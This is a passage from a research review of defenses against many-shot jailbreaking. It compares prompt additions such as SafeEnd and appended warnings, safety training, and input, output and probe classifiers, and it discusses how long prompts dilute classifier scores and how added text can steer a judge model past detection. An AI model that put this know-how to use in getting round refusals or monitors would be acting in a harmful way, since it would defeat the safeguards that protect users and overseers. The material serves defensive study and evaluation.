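The order of the text is a more serious problem. Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so later text cannot affect a token's representation. The last formula requires an example placed after the question to change how the model represents the question, but the example can only affect what the model computes afterwards, including where the answer begins. The account might still work if it described the shift at the start of the answer, but Chen and colleagues do not plot how SafeEnd changes the model's internal activity.

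Separate experiments also suggest that the effects of examples do not simply add up. *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?* tested four models on prompts that mixed harmful examples with examples of an assistant answering harmless questions. The harmless examples made some models less likely to comply with harmful requests and others more likely. These examples were not refusals, so the result does not directly contradict SafeEnd, but an explanation that simply adds up the examples' effects would need different values for each model.

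SafeEnd could work even if this explanation is wrong. Chen and colleagues compared SafeEnd with the In-Context Defense, using ten refusals, and with two training-based defenses, MTSA and MUSE. Both train a model to stay safe in conversations of several turns. MTSA uses reinforcement learning, and MUSE uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the success rates of many-shot jailbreaking on requests from HarmBench.

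| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| In-Context Defense | 55.0% | 34.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| MTSA | 28.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 14.5% | – | – |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.2% |

The dashes mark closed models, whose weights the researchers could not train. On the two open models, far fewer attacks succeeded with SafeEnd than with either trained defense. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted about 90% of the attacks without any defense, so SafeEnd had much less room to improve them. The weak result for the In-Context Defense closely matches Anthropic's result, which used a different model and different questions.

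The comparison doesn't show that changing the prompt beats training in general. MTSA and MUSE prepare a model for harmful conversations that develop over several turns, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained the same Llama model specifically on many-shot attacks. After that training, attacks succeeded about as rarely as they did with SafeEnd, although the two studies used different attacks and judges. A fair comparison would test SafeEnd and training on many-shot attacks with the same prompts.

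### Does position explain the difference?

Chen and colleagues also moved the refusal example to different places in the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. They used HarmBench and AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests.

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
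| After the final question | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The example was the same each time, so its wording cannot explain the difference, and neither can the number of refusals. On HarmBench, the attack success rate was 58.0% with one refusal at the start and 55.0% with the ten refusals in the In-Context Defense, only three points lower. Moving a single refusal from the start to the end lowered the rate by almost 54 points.

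This contradicts the prediction from Wei and colleagues' theory that only the totals matter. They noted that a defender could attach the safe examples after the conversation, but they did not report testing this.

The position test suggests a reason why Anthropic's warnings worked much better than its refusals. All 20 refusals came before the attack, while one of the two warnings came after it. Text close to where the model starts its answer may have more influence than text tens of thousands of tokens earlier.

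Wei and colleagues' comparison of the self-reminder with the In-Context Defense also fits this explanation. They placed the reminder only in the system message, ahead of the user's text. Against the optimized strings on Vicuna, it reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to 39%, while a single example of a refusal reduced it to 12%. Anthropic found that warnings worked better than refusals, but its warnings also came at the end. This is only a hint, because Wei and colleagues used a different model and attack, and much shorter prompts.

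Anthropic's experiment cannot confirm the explanation because it changed several things at once. The warnings were instructions rather than examples, and unlike the refusals, they told the model that someone might be trying to trick it. They also appeared both before and after the attack. Anil and colleagues never tested either warning alone. The caption to their graph mentions only the appended warning, but the description of the method clearly includes both. The table below shows which combinations have results against many-shot jailbreaking with more than ten shots.

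| Added text | Before the attack only | After the question only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written warning | No result | No result | 61% to 2% on Claude 2.0 |
| Refusal examples | 61% to 54% on Claude 2.0; 63.5% to 58.0% on Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B | No result |

Anthropic did not report results for a warning on only one side of the prompt, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from the warning's position. An operator could test this cheaply on any model it already uses.

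Even for refusals, the results do not show that lateness is what matters. A refusal at the end of the prompt comes later than one in the middle, but it also separates the final question from the answer. In the plain attack, an answer directly follows every earlier question, so text inserted after the final question interrupts the pattern. A refusal placed between the last harmful example and the final question would be almost as late without interrupting the pattern. Chen and colleagues do not report that arrangement, nor do they try a neutral sentence after the final question.

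If a neutral sentence worked nearly as well as a refusal or a warning, their content would explain little of the protection. That would worry defenders because the protection would then depend on the attack keeping its usual format. If only a refusal or a warning worked, the content would matter as well as the position, and the defense would be more likely to keep working when the format changes.

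### Doubts about the SafeEnd results

With SafeEnd, the prompt ends with an example question that has already been refused, so it is unclear what the model is responding to. It could return to the user's question and refuse it, repeat or extend the refusal in the example, or treat the exchange as finished and ask what the user wants next. A judge looking for harmful content would count all of these as successful defenses.

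Chen and colleagues append the example to the query but do not specify how they arrange the turns. The example could sit inside the user's message, as a quoted exchange after the question, or it could form separate turns that follow the question and leave it unanswered. These arrangements could produce different behavior, and a company adopting SafeEnd would have to choose between them.

Some of the results are so perfect that they add to this doubt. SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of Crescendo and X-Teaming, two attacks that lead a model toward harmful content over several turns, to 0.0% on all four models and both sets of requests. Without the defense, Crescendo succeeded on 100.0% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4o. The refusal may be very effective, but a model that responded to the example and ignored the user's question would produce the same results.

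The strongest evidence against this reading is that SafeEnd barely changed the models' scores on harmless tasks, including long-document ones, so the models evidently still find and answer ordinary questions. But the evidence doesn't include a test with a harmless question at the end of a many-shot attack. If a model answered that question and refused a harmful one in the same position, the result would clearly show that a model using SafeEnd can distinguish between them.

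The reported numbers of shots are also inconsistent. The main results are labelled "32-shot" and give undefended rates of 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen. But in the discussion of longer attacks, Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 shots, while Qwen starts at 22.0% with 32 shots and reaches 39.5% over the range up to 256. The main table therefore appears to give each model's highest rate at any length, not its rate at 32 shots. SafeEnd's rates in the table fit this reading, since they match the upper limits that Chen and colleagues give for 32 to 256 shots.

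The comparison is fair if the rates for MTSA and MUSE are also worst cases, but if they come from 32 shots, the trained defenses faced a weaker attack than the table implies. On Qwen, MUSE would then have reduced the success rate to 14.5% from 22.0% rather than from 39.5%. SafeEnd would still do better, but readers could not tell how much protection the trained defenses gave.

On Llama, attack success was highest at 64 shots and no higher at 256, although it should keep rising if, as the theory holds, every harmful example pushes the model further from refusal. Chen and colleagues plotted this drift only up to 16 shots. The number of harmful examples may not be the only influence on success, as Kim and colleagues' results also suggest.

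SafeEnd's prompts may have been short, too. An appendix gives their average length as 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o and 4,357 for DeepSeek-V3, including the added example. If those averages describe the many-shot tests, the attacks were far shorter than Anthropic's longest, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. One refusal might have less effect after a prompt that long, although it would still be next to the answer.

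Chen and colleagues used Meta's safety classifier, LlamaGuard-3, to judge whether each attack had succeeded. They acknowledge that it can make mistakes in both directions and call for more human evaluation. They also used it to check that the harmful examples in the attacks were unsafe, so any blind spots it has could affect both the attacks and the scores. Its errors are unlikely to explain a fall in the success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%, but they could easily account for a difference between 3% and 5%.

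The attacks were also unusually uniform. Every question in the harmful examples opened with the same three words, as did the question in SafeEnd's refusal example. This made the experiment more consistent, but it may also have helped the defense, because the refusal would fit the pattern of questions and answers that the model had picked up. Testing attacks with more varied wording would show whether the shared opening matters.

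None of the attackers was trying to get around SafeEnd, which is the most important limitation for anyone thinking of using it. The added example is fixed and published, so a real attacker could study it and adjust the attack. Chen and colleagues leave tests against such attackers to future work and say that SafeEnd may not replace training where stronger guarantees are needed.

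## The case for screening long prompts with a classifier

Training the model and adding text to the prompt both rely on the model under attack to refuse, and that model also has to continue the dialogue. An input classifier only has to detect whether the same prompt is an attack, and each explicit harmful answer in the prompt is further evidence that it is.

A classifier is also easier to replace, because developers can retrain it on a new attack without changing the main model or its other abilities. Prompts that pass the classifier reach the main model unchanged, whereas a standing warning in the prompt alters every one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic turned to classifiers after fine-tuning on successful attacks failed to generalize reliably, for example from text to code.

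When the classifier flags a prompt, the operator can block it, rewrite it to remove the suspicious part, or let the model answer and stop it if the answer turns harmful. The operator can also add something like the Cautionary Warning Defense to flagged prompts only. Anil and colleagues compared their work on prompts to Anthropic's handling of election questions, which the system identified and offered additional context for.

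### Results on many-shot attacks

The most direct test is in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which put Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The plain many-shot attack never succeeded, so to have something to measure, the researchers added text aimed at the classifier. This got the attack past the classifier, but it still failed against GPT-4o, so they left that combination out.

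The altered attack shows a weakness in the argument for a separate judge. Llama Guard 2 is also a language model that follows instructions, so text in the prompt can influence its classification even though it isn't continuing the dialogue.

Peng and colleagues mainly wanted to know how quickly a developer could repair such a gap. They assumed the developer had seen one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, including the altered many-shot attack. A language model wrote about 1,000 variations on each kind, and the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on these and an equal number of harmless prompts. They set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. On average, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for modified versions. The modified many-shot attacks used more shots.

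Those averages cover all six kinds of attack. Peng and colleagues plot many-shot jailbreaking separately but don't give the numbers. The attacks on Llama 3 8B must also have been short, because that model has a small context window.

The same study compared retraining the classifier with changing the prompt. A language model wrote a short reminder for each known attack, and the system appended the best-matching reminder to each new prompt. The reminders worked better than the fine-tuned classifier when both had only the original examples to learn from. Adding the generated variations cut the attacks' average success rate against the classifier from 12% to about 1.3%, but barely improved the reminders.

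Sharma and colleagues say that a classifier on the model's output mitigates many-shot jailbreaking, but they give no separate success rate for it. They also report that about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype, and that none of the successful attempts used many-shot jailbreaking. This is weak evidence, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and participants may seldom have tried an attack that they expected it to catch. In a later automated test on chemical weapons, improved classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. The test attacks were based on published methods, including many-shot jailbreaking, but these rates cover all the methods together.

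Sharma and colleagues' explanation for the absence is plausible. Many-shot jailbreaking doesn't hide its harmful intent, whereas the most successful participants rephrased questions to look innocent or elicited very long answers that the grader scored highly. Other results fit this explanation. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), PAIR's rewritten requests still succeeded more than half the time against a Llama model behind either of two existing classifiers. One of them, from OpenAI, also noticeably increased refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Classifiers probably work better against plain many-shot jailbreaking than against jailbreaks in general.

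### Why long prompts are hard to screen

Classifiers are usually smaller than the models they protect, and many accept less text. Llama Guard 2 takes 8,192 tokens, so Peng and colleagues cut the middle out of anything longer. At 340 tokens per shot, that leaves room for about 24 shots. An attack with 205 shots would lose almost nine-tenths of its text, but the rest would still be a series of harmful dialogues. If a long report had a single harmful passage in the middle, however, the cut would remove it.

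*Prompt Overflow* (2026) describes the usual alternative, which is to split the prompt into segments, score each one, and combine the scores, often by taking the highest. This should catch a plain many-shot attack, since almost every segment contains harmful examples. But it can miss evidence that becomes clear only when the main model reads the segments together.

A classifier that reads the whole prompt can still fail if it averages its evidence. Suppose that it gives each token j a score s_j and flags the prompt when the mean is above zero:

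mean score = (1/n) Σ s_j.

Suppose a classifier scores each harmful token +10 and each harmless token −1, then averages the scores across the prompt. If a 1,000-token prompt contains a passage of 200 harmful tokens, the mean is +1.2 and the classifier flags the prompt. If the same passage appears in a 100,000-token prompt, the mean is −0.98 and the prompt passes. If half the tokens are harmful, as they might be in a many-shot attack, the mean is +4.5 at any length.

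Taking the highest token score instead of the mean prevents dilution but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of a million tokens has about a 63% chance.

Length might also weaken a classifier even when no harmless text dilutes the harmful passage. To separate the two effects, *LongGuard* (2026) tests classifiers on prompts from 250 to 32,000 tokens. One version fills the extra space with harmless text, and the other repeats the harmful passage, which is closer to many-shot jailbreaking. The paper identifies a small set of internal components that retrieve the harmful passage, and reports fixes that restore detection without retraining but require extra computation. Its longest prompts are less than half as long as Anthropic's longest attacks.

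### Gemini and the move from short prompts to long ones

The largest published test on extremely long prompts comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds almost no computation because the main model has to process the prompt anyway.

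The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts. To test them on long ones, they surrounded harmful requests with code from public repositories. They built harmless prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, in a similar way from ordinary coding requests. They also asked Gemini models to judge the prompts directly. The results on long prompts were as follows.

| Classifier | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
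|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention probe, highest score per head | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Selected probe, highest rolling average | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 55.41% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The linear probe shows dilution most clearly. It missed only 13.69% of short attacks. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but nearly a million harmless tokens still outweigh the harmful ones. Replacing the weighted average with the highest score from each of the probe's heads (parallel scoring units) caught every attack but also flagged almost half of the harmless prompts.

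The selected probe takes weighted averages over short windows, ten tokens by default, and uses the highest average. A harmful passage raises the average of its window however long the prompt is, while a single stray token has less effect. The probe reached this accuracy without seeing long prompts in training. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much, because the recorded activity for those prompts did not fit in the memory of the researchers' processors.

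Kramár and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the problems their probes are designed to withstand, but each of these test prompts hides a harmful request in harmless code. A plain many-shot attack contains far more harmful text, so averaging should weaken detection less. The test prompts are closer to the attacks in Kim and colleagues' work, where harmless examples and length weakened refusals. A classifier that has learned only to spot harmful dialogues could miss those attacks, and the selected probe would have a better chance of catching them.

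### Cost, and watching the answer

A separate classifier has to read the whole prompt again. Sharma and colleagues estimated the added cost from 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, in which the input averaged about 19,300 tokens and the answer about 600. Their two classifiers, one for the input and one for the output, were both versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The input made up about 97% of the text the classifiers read.

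Classifying the answer therefore takes much less compute, and the amount doesn't grow with the length of the attack. It also avoids dilution, because the classifier's input excludes the invented dialogues. After each token, Sharma and colleagues' output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. In one test, some harmful information appeared before the system stopped the answer in about 1.2% of attempts.

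An output classifier fails when the answer looks harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that made the model replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

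To reduce that computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe in front of a larger classifier. The probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the classifier, and the system then decides the outcome from a weighted average of the two scores. By their estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. In a month-long trial on real traffic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The whole system used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation.

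Kramár and colleagues found similar savings with a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they used only when the probe's result was uncertain. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

Anthropic's 2026 system also resisted human attackers well. In about 198,000 attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, participants found one serious vulnerability, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. The difference could still be luck, since at the old rate participants would find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about one time in nine.

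These results cover jailbreaks in general, and the main analysis of the probes limited prompts to 20,000 tokens. About 59 shots of average length fit in that limit, far fewer than the numbers at which many-shot jailbreaking was most effective against Claude 2.0.

### False alarms and the choice between blocking and modifying

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. Take an invented service that receives 1,000,000 long prompts, of which 100 are many-shot attacks. Its classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 9,999 false alarms, and the share of flags that are real attacks is

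95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

A 1% false alarm rate is realistic, since the selected Gemini probe flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flagged prompts to be real attacks.

Blocking every flagged prompt would therefore turn away more than 100 innocent users for each attack it stopped. Suppose the operator instead adds a warning to flagged prompts, and 61% of attacks succeed without the warning and 2% with it, as in Anil and colleagues' results. The outcomes would be roughly as follows.

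| Policy | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmless prompts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Block flagged prompts | 3 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Add a warning to flagged prompts | 5 | 0 | 9,999 |
| Add a warning to every prompt | 2 | 0 | 999,900 |

Adding a warning to flagged prompts lets through two more attacks than blocking them, but spares almost 10,000 people a refusal, as long as the warning doesn't make the model refuse them. Compared with adding the warning to every prompt, it lets through three more attacks but leaves 99% of harmless prompts unchanged. The calculation assumes that the attacks the classifier misses are no stronger than the ones it catches, which would be wrong if attackers tuned their prompts to get past it.

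The right policy also depends on what a successful attack could do. Two more insults would matter far less than two more sets of instructions for a nerve agent, which might be intolerable. Anthropic blocks flagged exchanges about weapons of mass destruction and relies on the second classifier to keep false alarms down. In the invented service, a second classifier that kept 90 of the 95 attacks and 1% of the false alarms would leave 190 flags, nearly half of them real. To achieve this, the two classifiers must make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely on jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason to pair a probe with a classifier.

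In the trial on real traffic, the 2026 system would have refused 0.05% of requests. The previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues tested themselves refused 0.073%, and two of their intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but this overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, measured with a different classifier.

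A low average false-positive rate can also hide a high rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. Until classifiers improve, automatic blocking could hurt a chemist with a legitimate question much more than the average user, and the chemist would also benefit more from a second check or a warning.

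## Does training stop the attack or only delay it?

Anil and colleagues trained Claude models against many-shot jailbreaking and found that training only delayed the attack. It raised the intercept of the power law but did not change the slope, so a longer prompt could still succeed. Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope on a small Llama model. Both results may be right, because the two teams trained on attacks of different lengths. Neither team tested this by training the same model on both short and long attacks.

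### Anthropic's training experiments

Anil and colleagues first studied the training that chat models already receive. They measured the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary conversations. They tested both methods with insults, and reinforcement learning with deceptive requests as well. As training went on, harmful answers became less probable when the prompt contained few shots. But additional shots still raised their probability at about the same rate, so more training of this kind would probably not stop a long enough attack.

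A model can have a higher NLL without being safer. Reinforcement learning can change how tightly a model concentrates its probability on its most likely wordings, and tighter concentration lowers the probability of almost any answer written by someone else. To check this, the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities at six settings of the softmax temperature, which controls the concentration. The best setting lowered the intercept by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so most of the increase had another cause.

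The researchers then trained the model on the attack itself, aiming to make it answer harmlessly whatever came before. Each supervised example had 1 to 10 shots, a final question and a harmless final answer. The shot questions, the shot answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which made eight combinations.

Tests of this model used prompts of up to 30 shots. When the shots contained harmful answers, training raised the intercept but barely changed the slope, whether or not the questions were harmful. When the shots contained harmless answers, the slope went to zero, so the model no longer benefited from harmless examples.

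To test targeted reinforcement learning, the researchers took a model that had not yet been through that stage and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. The intercept again rose and the slope stayed the same. Changing up to half of the prompt mix made no qualitative difference, so a shortage of attack prompts probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers also saw no significant change in the floor, K.

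The conference version of the paper reports the same training results as the April 2024 version, but it describes the model used for targeted reinforcement learning as "a smaller Claude 2.0 instance", while the April version names Claude Instant. Both versions allow that a different kind of training might work better, so a later success would not contradict them.

A delay can also be very long. If K is zero, multiplying C by r multiplies the number of shots an attacker needs by

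r^(1/α).

Doubling C quadrupled the number of shots needed in the earlier example, but when α is 0.1 it multiplies that number by 1,024. An attack that used to need 64 shots would then need about 65,000, or some 22 million tokens. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. It protects larger models less, since they had larger exponents in the tests, and attackers may be able to lower the intercept again by adding another jailbreak.

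### How the studies differ

The table compares Anthropic's two targeted experiments with Ackerman and Panickssery's work on Llama 3.1 8B and with Meta's claim in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

| | Claude, supervised | Claude, reinforcement learning | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Probably Claude 2.0 | Claude Instant or a smaller Claude 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1; comparison covers 405B |
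| Shots in training | 1–10 | Up to 10 | 8–49 for harmful requests, 8–65 for insults | Not published |
| Shots in tests | 1–30 | Up to about 32 | 0–48 | Up to 256 |
| Training data | Up to 1,073 million tokens, probably | Up to 200 steps | About 4,000 examples | Not published |
| Measure | NLL of the whole answer | NLL of the whole answer | NLL per token, and judged answers | Violation rate |
| Fitted line | Power law with a floor, K | Power law with a floor, K | Straight line without a floor | None published |
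| Reported effect | Higher intercept, same slope | Higher intercept, same slope | Flatter slope | Attack "effectively" neutralized |

The training lengths for Llama 3.1 8B apply only to the attack examples. The ordinary conversations in the same training data ranged in length from 1 to 40.

The unit for Anthropic's supervised data is a guess, because the graph labels it as reinforcement learning steps, which can't be right for supervised training. The values may be token counts, which are often successive powers of two, as these are. If so, Anthropic used far more data than Ackerman and Panickssery. Even if each of Ackerman and Panickssery's 4,000 examples had filled the 8,192 tokens they allowed, the total would be about 33 million tokens, roughly a thirtieth of Anthropic's maximum. More data is therefore unlikely to explain Ackerman and Panickssery's flatter slope.

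Meta published no curve showing how the attack's success changes with the number of shots, so its claim is consistent with training either stopping the attack or only delaying it. If training only raised the intercept, a model could be safe at 256 shots and still fail at 1,000.

### Possible reasons for the different slopes

The difference in training lengths is the most promising explanation. Ackerman and Panickssery tested their model only on attacks no longer than those in its training, while Anil and colleagues tested theirs on attacks up to three times as long as the longest in its training. Training might flatten the slope only over the lengths it covers.

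If that were the whole explanation, Anthropic's curves should have been flat up to 10 shots and then bent downward. The researchers describe no such bend and report that training left the slope largely unchanged, which suggests that training failed to flatten the curves even at the lengths it covered.

The length of the shortest training attacks may matter as much as the length of the longest. Ackerman and Panickssery did not train on attacks with fewer than 8 shots, so their training may have strengthened resistance to long attacks more than to short ones. That would raise the right-hand end of the line and flatten the slope, or turn it positive, as happened on the second harmful set. The flat slope would then partly reflect the choice of training lengths and be a poor basis for predicting what happens at 300 shots.

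Results on the third harmful set are slight evidence of this. The two judges rated 100% and 99% of the tuned model's answers appropriate with no shots, 93% and 92% at 4 shots, and 96% at 28. The model did worst at 4 shots, a length missing from its training attacks. But the differences are small, and the other sets don't show the same pattern.

The difference in how NLL is measured is a less likely explanation. Anil and colleagues sum the NLL over the whole answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery average it over the tokens. If the test answers have the same average length at every number of shots, dividing by that length moves the whole line down on a logarithmic plot and leaves its slope unchanged. Averaging each answer separately gives short answers more weight, but the effect would have to be large to turn a clearly sloping line into a flat one.

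The form of the fitted line matters more, because a power law with a positive K flattens as shots accumulate, and a straight line fitted to the same points could show this as a smaller slope. Part of the effect of Ackerman and Panickssery's training may therefore have been to raise K. Either a smaller slope or a higher K would give lasting protection. Neither would explain a positive slope, because under the power law more shots never make the harmful answer less probable.

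Ackerman and Panickssery's result doesn't depend on whether the vertical axis is logarithmic. The slopes quoted earlier match a line fitted to the NLL itself, but they also give slopes for its logarithm, as the power law requires. On insults, tuning changed the logarithmic slope from −0.013 to +0.001 per doubling of the number of shots. On the first harmful set, the slope was −0.011 after tuning, half the −0.022 of the untuned model under sanitized attack.

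A more basic problem for both measures is that NLL measures how probable a particular wording is. On the first harmful set, the tuned model's NLL fell from about 1.26 per token at 1 shot to 1.07 at 48. For a 100-token answer, that drop makes the exact wording more than 100 million times more probable. Yet the judges rated 98% of the model's answers appropriate. Much of the change may come from the model picking up the style of the harmful answers while remaining very unlikely to start one.

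This could also explain two puzzling results. Anthropic's supervised training, which taught the model to write harmless answers but never harmful ones, flattened the slope only for harmless answers. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slopes most when they trained the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful replies, a method they abandoned as too dangerous. In both cases the slope flattened for the kind of answer the model had learned to write, perhaps because it had little left to learn from the examples in the prompt. No one tested this explanation directly, but it is a reason not to treat the slope as a pure measure of safety.

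Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented turn markers in their training data, but they report no slopes in their main text for a model trained without the markers. It is also unclear how the markers would explain the disagreement. Anthropic doesn't describe testing its trained models on unfamiliar markers, so its training seems to have failed even on the format used in training. Varied markers might lead a model to learn a more general rule, but this is still conjecture.

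The role of model size is also a conjecture. Ackerman and Panickssery use it to explain why unfamiliar markers weakened attacks on their untuned model, not why training flattened the slope. The two studies also disagree less about markers than they seem to. Anil and colleagues tested changed markers on insults and found that they changed the intercept but not the slope. The same was true of the untuned Llama model on insults. Its slope changed only on harmful requests, which Anil and colleagues didn't include in their formatting test.

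Anthropic ran its targeted reinforcement learning on one of its smaller models, and that didn't flatten the slope either. Larger models might be harder to train against the attack, since they learn faster from examples.

### The Bayesian account

Arora and colleagues' Bayesian formula suggests why ordinary safety training would only delay the attack. In the simplest case, there are two explanations for the text so far: it comes from a harmful assistant or a safe one. Let ρ_H and ρ_S be the prior probabilities of these explanations, and let a and b be the probabilities that a harmful and a safe assistant would give the harmful answer in a shot. After n shots, the probability of another harmful answer is

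p(n) = [ρ_H a^(κn+1) + ρ_S b^(κn+1)] / [ρ_H a^(κn) + ρ_S b^(κn)],

where κ measures how much the model learns from each shot. The two explanations become equally likely when

n = ln(ρ_S / ρ_H) / [κ ln(a / b)].

Training can change this in several ways. Lowering ρ_H makes the starting odds worse for the attacker, much like raising the intercept. Lowering κ makes each shot count for less, much like reducing the slope. Lowering a, the value p(n) approaches as n grows, limits how probable the harmful answer can become, which is equivalent to raising K.

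Arora and colleagues looked for these changes in small models that they trained from scratch on artificial sequences, drawn in equal shares from five random processes. They then fine-tuned each model on sequences from only one process, so the other four stood in for behavior that safety training is meant to suppress. To see whether that behavior would return, they put examples from the suppressed processes in the prompt.

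A little fine-tuning strongly changed the prior but left the models' knowledge of the suppressed processes largely intact, so examples could bring the behavior back. More fine-tuning degraded that knowledge too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped working, although the paper is inconsistent about the reason. According to its text, the prior shifts more slowly in larger models while the knowledge changes at about the same point in all of them, but according to a caption, the loss of knowledge also slows with size.

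Direct preference optimization changed more than the prior. It reduced the models' probabilities for correct continuations of all five processes, including the favored one, and with enough training every formula fitted the curves worse. The theory suggests that light training mostly changes the prior, while heavier training can change what the model has learned, possibly including things its developers want to keep. It therefore doesn't imply that training can only delay the attack.

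The researchers also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had a lower fitted prior for harmful answers on HarmBench and for undesirable answers on three personality tests. But with enough examples, the fitted probability that the unsafe behavior was the right one to continue still rose until it leveled off, and many-shot jailbreaking worked. This is another reason not to apply Meta's claim to the 8B version.

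Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with the original training, to change more than the prior. Other formulas fit the curves about equally well, so they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, and the lower prior is an interpretation that depends on their formula. The base model's performance also degraded in long prompts, which makes the comparison less reliable.

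The Bayesian account fits Anthropic's ordinary training better than training aimed at the attack. In the artificial experiments, the researchers never trained a model to return to the favored process after a run of examples from a suppressed one. Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model to do the equivalent. Their later paper does not discuss the Bayesian account, but the account can be extended to cover it. Their training may have added a third explanation for the text, that of an assistant that misbehaves repeatedly and then refuses. Harmful shots are just as likely under this explanation as under that of a consistently harmful assistant, so more shots would not change the odds between the two, and the slope would be flat.

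The extension also suggests how the defense might fail. In the training data, the refusal always came within 65 shots. If the model learned to expect a refusal by then, a prompt with 300 harmful answers and no refusal would look more like a transcript of a consistently harmful assistant. The model might instead have learned to refuse the final question however many shots come before it. Tests at 48 shots can't show which of these it learned.

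### An experiment to settle the question

To settle the question, researchers could train six copies of one model with a long context window, such as Llama 3.1 8B. One copy would train on attacks of 1 to 10 shots, another on 8 to 65, and a third on 100 to 300. The other three would use the same lengths but include invented markers. All six would get the same number of attack examples and the same ordinary conversations.

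Each copy would then face attacks of 1 to about 350 shots. At 340 tokens per shot, the longest attack would use nearly 120,000 tokens, which fits in the 128,000-token window that Meta specifies.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Every copy has a higher intercept and the original slope | Training only delays the attack |
| Each slope is flat over the trained lengths and turns downward beyond them | Training protects the model only at the lengths it covers |
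| Only the copies trained with invented markers have flat slopes | The markers explain the disagreement |
| Copies trained on short attacks stay flat up to 350 shots | Training stops the attack, at least up to that length |

The researchers would need to judge the model's own answers as well as measure the NLL. They should also record the probability that the answer starts with a refusal, since that doesn't depend on how familiar the model is with the wording of a harmful answer. They could also use prompts of a fixed total length with different numbers of harmful shots, to separate the effect of the examples from that of length.

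The compute needed seems manageable. Four thousand attacks averaging 200 shots would total about 270 million tokens, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic appears to have used in its supervised experiment. Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1 70B would take much more compute but would show whether the result holds for a larger model that learns faster from its prompt.

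## Do the defenses survive altered, composed and adaptive attacks?

A slope that stayed flat up to 350 shots would show only that a model resists the plain attack. Attackers can also change how the prompt looks, add a second jailbreak (a composed attack), or study the defense and design a prompt to get past it (an adaptive attack).

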